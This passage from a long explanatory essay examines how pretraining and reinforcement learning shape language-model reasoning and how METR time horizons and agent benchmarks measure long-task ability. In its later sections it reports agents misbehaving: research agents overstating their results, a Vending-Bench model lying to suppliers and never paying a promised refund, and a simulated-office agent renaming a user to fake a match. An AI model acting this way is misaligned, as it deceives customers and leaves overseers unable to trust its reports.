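However, a predictor doesn't necessarily write what it has worked out. Suppose someone gives a base model the prompt "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is". People writing today would probably continue with "still unknown", so a perfect predictor would too, even if the network had found a cure. Presenting the prompt as a page from a medical textbook of 2050 doesn't help much, because such pages on today's internet are mainly fiction or people's experiments with prompts. For simple facts, the likely continuation is generally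 true, but a model can also improve its predictions further by modelling people's errors and habits more exactly.

More than one cause may also be consistent with the same texts, as with the object moving in a circle. The doctors' case histories might fit several theories of the disease, and the model can't test the theories by treating some patients and not others.

A predictor can still outperform the people it learned from if it always chooses the most probable option. Suppose that each of many chess players finds the best move in a position 60% of the time and otherwise plays one of several bad moves, with no bad move especially common. A good predictor gives the best move a probability of 60%. It plays as well as the average player if it picks moves according to these probabilities, but it finds the best move every time if it always picks the most probable one. In 2024, researchers trained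 a transformer on the games of weak chess players and found that it could play better than any of them in this way. The method removes scattered mistakes, but not a mistake that most players share.

Labelling the training examples with their results can also help. The Decision Transformer, a 2021 model, learned to predict actions from records that included how well each attempt turned out. After training on random walks through a small network of points, it could produce short routes when given a good result as the target. Both methods select the better parts of recorded human or random behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning makes this selection part of training.

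### How reinforcement learning changes the objective

For mathematics and programming, developers mostly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an output is correct. GRPO is a common method.

1. The model receives a problem and writes several complete attempts, one token at a time.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs the code against a set of tests. A correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.
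3. The computer compares each reward with the average for that problem and divides by the standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight are correct, each of them scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.
4. Training makes the tokens in the attempts with positive scores more probable and those in the other attempts less probable.
5. The changed model makes new attempts, and the process repeats.

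McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, writes pretraining and reinforcement learning as short, nearly identical programs. Both go through a sequence and make each token more or less probable after the tokens before it. Pretraining makes a token more probable because it came next in an existing text, while reinforcement learning does so because the token was part of an attempt that succeeded. McGoldrick compares this to two chess programs, one that has learned to predict grandmasters' moves and another that has explored every possible game and picks the move most likely to win. It would be odd to call the second chess program a next-move predictor, even though it also produces one move at a time.

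When reinforcement learning rewards correctness, any correct solution gets the full reward regardless of its wording, and a mistake gets none, even if human authors often make it. The model also continues from its own text during training, so it practices recovering from its own mistakes, which teacher forcing doesn't let it do.

But reinforcement learning gives very little feedback. In pretraining, the model's prediction of every token is checked against the actual token, whereas in reinforcement learning an attempt of 5,000 tokens is only marked right or wrong, which gives at most one bit of information. If all eight attempts fail, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. A network without pretraining would almost always fail every attempt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of writing one particular ten-token answer at random would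 be about 1 in 10⁴⁷. In Go, by contrast, a program could learn by playing against itself without any human games, because even a random game has a winner.

Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, in many cases, the method can work only if the base model already gives good solutions enough probability.

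### Can the base model already solve the problems?

If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, a base model should be able to find them too, given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

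1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 1% of the time will probably fail a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

One study compared base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained models did much better when given one attempt at each problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On one set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on problems with pictures gave similar results, although most of these used starting models that already had some further training. In one training run, the share of training problems solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

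A model that makes hundreds of attempts may sometimes guess a right answer. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved. Each model had solved 25 such problems. The base model had used sound reasoning at least once on 24 of them, and the trained model on 23. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as practised at the time, made models find correct solutions more often but didn't give them new ways of reasoning.

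In tests, training a small model to predict a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve. This method, known as distillation, is still next-token prediction, but on better text. The result shows that the limit on what a model can learn from prediction depends on the text, though someone first has to produce the better solutions.

Later studies have often found the same pattern in short training runs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. Longer training sometimes also produced modest improvements in reasoning.

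### A few words that change the answer

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities the base model already has, a much smaller change to the model's output might bring them out too. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed only the first two tokens of a base model's answer. When Olmo-3-7B's answers began with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", its accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems rose from 42% to 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning reached 75%. That training had also made such openings more common, raising the probability of this one from 0.14 to 0.65.

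Wang and colleagues traced the effect to the training data. In the last part of Olmo's next-token prediction training, before reinforcement learning, 83% of the artificial examples of written reasoning begin with "Okay". They replaced "okay" with "chicken" in a sample of this data and retrained the model. When answers started with "Chicken", the retrained model's accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the original data. With the original data, this opening led the model to make up a problem about chicken nuggets.

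This is strong evidence that next-token prediction can teach a model to reason at length. But it doesn't show that human writing alone would have been enough, because language models wrote the artificial examples. Models that write long reasoning have usually learned to do so through reinforcement learning, so a recent "base model" may have learned indirectly from another model's rewards. Human text probably contributes too, since "Okay" improved Olmo's accuracy even before this part of training.

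A good opening doesn't always help as much. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to get Qwen3-4B-Base to match a version trained with reinforcement learning. They tested the base model on 120 difficult problems from the American competition AIME.

| How the answer was produced | Solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
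| Base model, with about 4% of tokens from the trained model | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

In the third row, both models ran at every step, and the trained model supplied the token wherever their most probable tokens differed. The base model supplied the other 96% of tokens, but each of the trained model's tokens also affected everything after it. The answers became almost twice as long as the base model's own. Inserting words such as "Wait" by a fixed rule didn't have the same effect, so the benefit depended on choosing the right word at the right point.

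Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning only makes a model's likely answers more likely. They raised the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth power and rescaled them, which would turn a 60% and 40% split between two answers into about 84% and 16%. This improved scores by 2 to 4 points on an easier set of problems but brought no consistent gain on AIME. Reinforcement learning therefore changed the model's choices in a more specific way, although only at a few places in the text.

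### Problems that become solvable

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls, because it can lose more problems than it gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems through training. The trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it no longer solved a larger number that the base model had been able to solve.

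They attribute the losses to training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably high enough to make at least one success in 256 attempts almost certain. More training on that problem can't improve its success within 256 attempts, but it still concentrates probability on a few favoured solutions. On average over two benchmarks, the last three quarters of training raised first-attempt success only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

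Chen and colleagues therefore gave most weight to problems the model hadn't yet solved and skipped those it often solved. When every attempt at a problem fails, their method makes those attempts less probable, so the model can learn from failures alone. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by models with 7 billion parameters.

| | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
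|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| Emphasis on unsolved problems | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

The 10-point improvement on AIME 2025 amounts to only three problems, because the competition had 30. On two other benchmarks, the new method only matched the base model at 256 attempts. Failing all 256 attempts also doesn't mean that a problem is out of reach, since a model with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt would do that 77% of the time. The study shows that Yue and colleagues' measure can hide new abilities, but gives only limited evidence of how many there are.

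In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) made the question easier to answer by controlling everything the model saw in pretraining. They trained a small transformer from scratch on a game in which strings of letters expand and contract according to fixed rules. For example, "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to reduce a long string to a given letter, rewarding it only for the right final letter in the right format.

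The solutions to the harder problems were too long to write out in the 256 tokens allowed. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of a set of 80 problems, and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several steps into one, such as going straight from "bae" to "a", and to reuse these shortcuts, although the pretraining data contained no combined steps.

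For comparison, Abdulsalam and colleagues had the pretrained model make attempts, kept the successful ones and trained it further on them with next-token prediction. The model improved faster at first but soon stopped improving. A successful attempt can still contain a wrong step, and next-token prediction teaches the model to copy that step too. Reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts, so it makes steps that occur mostly in failures less likely.

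Pretraining still mattered a great deal, because it had to provide sequences of steps for reinforcement learning to shorten. The shortcuts appeared reliably only if the pretraining text often contained several contractions in a row. When the text had about as many contractions but fewer in a row, far fewer shortcuts appeared.

The method also worked with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on problems about simplifying logical circuits. Researchers first taught it to simplify one part of a circuit at a time. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty within 16 attempts, whereas before it had rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. In 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly used a shortcut that no training problem had required. These results show that reinforcement learning can build new procedures from familiar steps.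 However, the length limit made the shortcuts necessary, and a model with more room might have solved the same problems step by step.

### When does practice create a new ability?

Reinforcement learning seems to add most when problems are a little too hard for the base model. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised success within 128 attempts by up to 42% on tasks just beyond the range of pretraining. There was no such gain on tasks that pretraining had already covered or that were far outside its range. Progress can also take a long time to appear. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models went through long periods with hardly any success before suddenly learning to solve the training problems, so a shorter run would have suggested that they couldn't learn the task.

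Researchers have also looked inside the networks for new abilities, with mixed results. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning changes what a model writes without changing how it internally represents errors in arithmetic. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features related to reasoning that were nearly absent early in reinforcement learning and clearly present at the end. The two studies examined different things, so they may both be right.

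Part of the disagreement comes from what people count as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length, much as in LeCun's formula. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time. It then solves the problem about once in 70,000 attempts, so it would probably fail even with 1,024 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the accuracy of each step to 98%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. Reinforcement learning can therefore let a model solve new problems by improving the skills it already has, without teaching it any new kind of step.

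A base model can find a short solution by trying many times, but the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the length of the solution. For long tasks, making each step more reliable therefore matters more than making more attempts. This helps explain why Yue and colleagues got such different results from Abdulsalam and colleagues.

### Rewarding a model for reasoning about the next token

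Reinforcement learning can also use ordinary text, which doesn't come with a program to check answers. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere proposed a method for this called Reinforcement Pre-Training. The model reads the beginning of a text, reasons in writing about what comes next, and then predicts the next token. It gets a reward if its prediction matches the text. This turns every text into a source of problems with known answers, as Gurung and Lapata did with whole chapters of novels.

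In the published experiment, a model with 14 billion parameters learned from texts about competition mathematics. It predicted text more accurately afterward and became a better starting point for ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics. But the model had already learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show that the method could replace ordinary pretraining.

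The method also takes a lot of compute. If a model makes eight attempts with 1,000 tokens of reasoning each, it writes 8,000 tokens to learn from one token of text. Developers could use the method only for tokens that take real thought, such as the result of a calculation or the name of the culprit in a detective novel. But the reward still depends on what the author wrote, so a model that reasons its way to the correct answer gets no reward if the author made a mistake. The method rewards better reasoning about human texts, but predicting the text can still conflict with giving the true answer.

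### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 conversation with Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent system should learn what will happen. He doesn't regard predicting the next token as a real goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, he argued, no action is right or wrong, so the model can't learn from the consequences of what it does. He thinks animals and people learn mainly by acting and seeing the results.

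Patel later replied that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. Pretraining gives reinforcement learning a model that already gets some answers right, and the experiments above support him on this. Once a program checks the model's answers, the model also has a goal in something like Sutton's sense, and the result of each attempt changes its later behavior.

Another reply is that prediction is central to human intelligence too. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people are predictors of their next sensory input in the same sense that language models are predictors of tokens. This answers the claim that a predictor can't be intelligent, but only part of Sutton's objection. What people sense next depends on what they have just done, so prediction teaches them about the effects of their actions. A pretraining text stays the same whatever the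 model predicts, and can only describe the effects of other people's actions.

Sutton's objection therefore applies more to base models than to the systems people use. Those systems have learned from consequences, but mostly on tasks that developers chose and could check. Their parameters usually stay fixed during use, so a model that gives bad advice learns from the result only if developers collect it for later training. This matters little for a mathematical problem with a definite answer, but more when the result of a decision depends on how other people respond.

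### What mathematical proofs say about the two kinds of training

In the autumn of 2026, AI models proved several well-known conjectures. One was the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves from 1991, which OpenAI's models proved in October. No one had written a proof for the models to reproduce, so these results show that models aren't limited to what people have already worked out. But developers also train their leading models with reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from these results whether prediction alone would be enough.

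How an AI solves a mathematical problem offers a clue to what pretraining and reinforcement learning each contribute. According to *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, says AI could solve an open problem by grinding through an enormous proof, connecting ideas from different areas, or constructing a new theory. An AI system made progress on the unit distance problem in geometry by applying an idea from a different area of mathematics. Connecting ideas draws on wide reading, which a model gets from pretraining. A very long proof mainly requires reliable steps, and reinforcement learning can improve that reliability.

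Mathematics also makes it unusually easy to benefit from many attempts. If a computer can check formal proofs, even a base model's rare successes would be useful, such as one in a thousand attempts. For long proofs, though, its success rate may be so low that no practical number of attempts would help.

The evidence supports a version of the extension argument in which prediction comes first and reinforcement learning follows. Predicting text gives a model knowledge and many reasoning steps, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to choose and combine those steps well enough to solve longer problems. Scaling up prediction would improve the starting point, but further progress also requires tasks that the model can sometimes solve and a reliable way to tell when it has succeeded.

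## How long a project can models carry out, alone or in teams?

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of how long a task AI agents can complete. Kaplan extrapolated it to the work of whole organisations.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It pays them extra for speed or success, as emptysqua.re's *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person succeeds in 1 hour and another in 4, the task counts as 2 hours long.

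An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. For a task of length t, the agent's predicted chance of success is

1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

METR fits h and β separately for each model. When the task length t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a model with an h of 4 hours and a β of 1 has an 80% horizon of 1 hour.

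A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary widely. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

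METR also counts a task as long only if it doesn't split easily into independent parts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as one-hour tasks. Debugging a complex system can be a long task, because each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. This definition of length is stricter than the one in premise 4 of the extension argument, which requires only a longer sequence.

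### From two seconds to a working week

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
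| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | |

The rows are not strictly comparable because they draw on different sources and sets of tasks. The figures from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which uses a larger set of tasks than the original measurements from March 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate for Opus 4.6. METR released another set of tasks in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats The Information's report of the result for Astra. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, and the correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate it.

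From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every 196 days, a 3.6-fold increase per year. The doubling time was 131 days when measured from 2023 and 89 days when measured from 2024. In the November update, the doubling time is about 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. She thought there was only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, the length of a working week.

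*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, links the faster growth since 2024 to the growth of reinforcement learning. It predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the computing budget. The November figure doesn't clearly show this slowdown.

The series offers some evidence about what pretraining can achieve without much reinforcement learning. GPT-4 had a horizon of a few minutes, and GPT-4o, released in May 2024, still had one of only about 6 minutes. Developers then began large-scale reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics, and horizons grew to hours. Models also improved in other ways over the same period, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the growth.

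### How reliable are the estimates?

The task set METR used until November had 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the length of the rest. In May 2026, when it added results for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models of 2025 fell.

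A later METR analysis, from March 2026, suggests that 80% of METR's task-length estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks are probably shorter than METR estimated, since a task can rank among the longest just because its length was overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

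A few tasks can also change a result greatly. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, roughly 15% of the total, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing a handful of machine learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

To fit its curve, METR also assumes that a task becomes harder for AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and recalculated the horizons of 26 models. Tasks of 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks of 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both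 are tenfold increases. Some of the progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was easier for this reason, but later progress was not.

The growth rate of the horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in its estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the estimates could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people half as long as METR estimates, every horizon is also half as long but still doubles as often. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error varied with task length, for example because METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

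### Ord's constant failure rate

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why agents fail more often on longer tasks. Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task involves. Its success rate then falls the way a radioactive substance decays:

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

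This is LeCun's compounding formula with minutes instead of tokens. It uses one number per model, the 50% horizon, to predict the longest task the model can do at any given level of reliability. The 80% horizon should be log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of it. A model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 3 hours 13 minutes, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes.

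METR's 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's model predicts. On the original tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, for which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. The measured figure was 25 minutes, as the forum user tdko noted when it came out. For Opus 4.6, the model predicts 3 hours 51 minutes, but METR's curve gives a little over 1 hour.

This could happen even if Ord were right about every kind of task. Suppose a model is good at half of the tasks, with a 50% horizon of 30 hours, and bad at the other half, with a 50% horizon of 1 hour, and each kind follows Ord's formula exactly. Across all the tasks, its success rate drops to 80% at 42 minutes and to 50% at about 3 hours 38 minutes. The first time is about a fifth of the second, close to the ratio for GPT-5. GPT-5 also always solved some tasks of around two hours and never solved others, which suggests large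 differences between tasks of the same length.

Another part of the gap comes from the curve METR fits to the results. Models occasionally fail tasks that take people only a few minutes, where the curve puts success at almost certain, and a few such failures flatten the whole curve. When METR's analyst counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. The 80% horizon thus rose from about a tenth of the 50% horizon to more than a fifth.

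METR's analyst also tried a Weibull curve, which extends Ord's formula by letting the failure rate change with task length. It predicted results on held-out tasks about as well as METR's usual curve. To match GPT-5's two horizons, the failure rate per minute would have to fall by roughly half with each tenfold increase in task length. The version that predicted best gave every model the same slope, so much of the difference between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 may be noise.

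The comparison is evidence against a single constant failure rate for all tasks, but it doesn't show that errors become more frequent as an agent works. The 80% figure matters more to anyone who wants to rely on an agent, and it has been several times shorter than the headline figure.

### Tasks without an automatic check

METR designed its original tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program could check, but most jobs are not like this. METR found early on that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole.

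The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore includes open-ended tasks as well as longer ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design a new AI evaluation that METR could use in its research. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it can't yet estimate how quickly models are improving at them. Most of the human times for the longer tasks are again estimates.

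OpenAI has published figures on the tasks its own researchers give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The November follow-up by OpenAI estimated how often agents finish such tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

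| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

Treating the table's two bands as tasks of 3 and 6 hours and drawing METR's curve through both points gives rough time horizons. The 50% horizon rises from about 54 minutes in March to 2 hours 21 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. Each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the models' improvement.

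Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data like these to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. He estimates that the 80% horizon on internal work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while figures based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. But those longer horizons are extrapolations from an index of benchmark scores, not METR measurements. The task lengths may not be comparable either, because METR times people who are new to a task, as a freelancer would be, and thinks that someone familiar with the project would often be faster. A task that METR counts as two hours long could therefore count as much less at OpenAI. This would explain some of the gap, but probably not a factor of 33.

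Tests on other real work gave similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where Hong works. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two models in the title, which lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

### Open-ended research

Research is a harder test, because part of the work is deciding what to try. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed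 to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions from unpublished research, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all of the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

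One training method and two research questions are a small sample, but the agents in both studies could build and run experiments over a long project, though they fell short of the experiments' goals. The inflated write-ups are a particular problem for long projects because an agent that misjudges an early result may build on it for days.

### Running a small business

Running a business is also difficult because the work never finishes. The owner has to keep making reasonable decisions for months, and a mistake can cost money long afterwards.

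Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 per day. It finds suppliers by email, orders stock, sets prices and collects the cash. Each decision is easy, but a run can take more than 20 million tokens. The agent sees only the most recent 30,000 and has to keep notes about the rest.

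Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging about $2,200 in money and goods over five runs. The one person who tried the task finished with $844. But the model's worst run ended at $476, and every model had some runs that collapsed. Typically, an agent acted as if an order had arrived when it had not, failed to restock the machine, and then misread the situation more and more badly. In one run, the model treated its business as closed and the continuing daily fee as a crime, which it tried to report to the FBI. The failures showed no clear connection with when the agent's context filled up, so forgetting earlier text doesn't explain them.

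Later models became much steadier. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 in the second version of the benchmark, which simulates a full year. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. The model's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and it lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it never paid. Several generations of models have come out since.

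In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs also let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop, a small self-service store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model ran it for about a month and lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and told people to send payments to an account that did not exist. It also failed to take up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online, saying only that it would keep the request in mind.

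In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, but it helped little and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Requiring the shopkeeper to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more. Both agents were still easy to mislead. They were keen on a contract to buy onions at a fixed price for later delivery until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures.

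Length alone doesn't explain these failures. The shopkeeper could keep going for weeks, but its customers, unlike software tests, had their own aims and could learn how to influence it, for example to get discounts.

### Simulated companies and teams of agents

*TheAgentCompany* (2024) tested whether agents could do the everyday work of a small software company. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere built a simulated company with its own files, project software and chat system, and used language models to play the colleagues. The 175 tasks came from software development, project management, finance, human resources and administration. The best agent in the first version completed 24% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro later reached 30%. Agents had particular trouble chatting with colleagues and navigating office software. One agent couldn't find the right person to ask, so it renamed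 another user to match the name it was looking for. These models are now far out of date, but the tasks were short by today's standards, so the low scores show that a task can be hard for reasons other than its length.

Teams of agents have done much better at building software. In January 2026, Cursor, which makes programming tools, reported that hundreds of agents had worked for about a week on a web browser and written more than a million lines of code. At first, all the agents had equal status and chose their own work from a shared list. They held on to tasks for too long, so that 20 agents got about as much done as two or three, and they avoided difficult problems because no agent was responsible for them. Cursor then had some agents plan the work and create tasks, while others only carried them out.

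The following month, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described a team of 16 agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 that wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux operating system, though it relied on an existing compiler, GCC, for one early step and produced slower code than GCC did. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones.

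Carlini's agents had no manager and coordinated through shared files, each choosing its own tasks. This worked well while there were many separate tests to pass. Compiling Linux was one large task, so all 16 agents ran into the same error, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the files and leaving a random selection to the new compiler, so each agent could find different errors. The project depended on already having a correct C compiler for comparison, which was an unusually good way to check the work.

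In everyday research, people still do much of the coordinating. OpenAI's researchers often run several agents at once. By October 2026, the median researcher used about $2,400 of agent work per day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Asked a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep these agents. But according to OpenAI's September report, people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide when to release a system.

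## Can the argument be extended to organisations and markets?

Taken literally, the extension argument is that the records of a company or a market are a very long text that a model could learn to continue.

Such a text already exists for a market, because an exchange records every order, cancellation and trade with its exact time. An organisation has no single record, so someone would have to merge its minutes, emails, contracts, invoices and accounts and sort them by date. If each of 10,000 employees writes 4,000 tokens of email per working day, or about 40 short messages, the emails alone come to 10 billion tokens a year. That is 10,000 times the length of the million-token inputs on which Anthropic's June models lost accuracy, so a model would have to rely on summaries and searches.

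### How many organisations can a model learn from?

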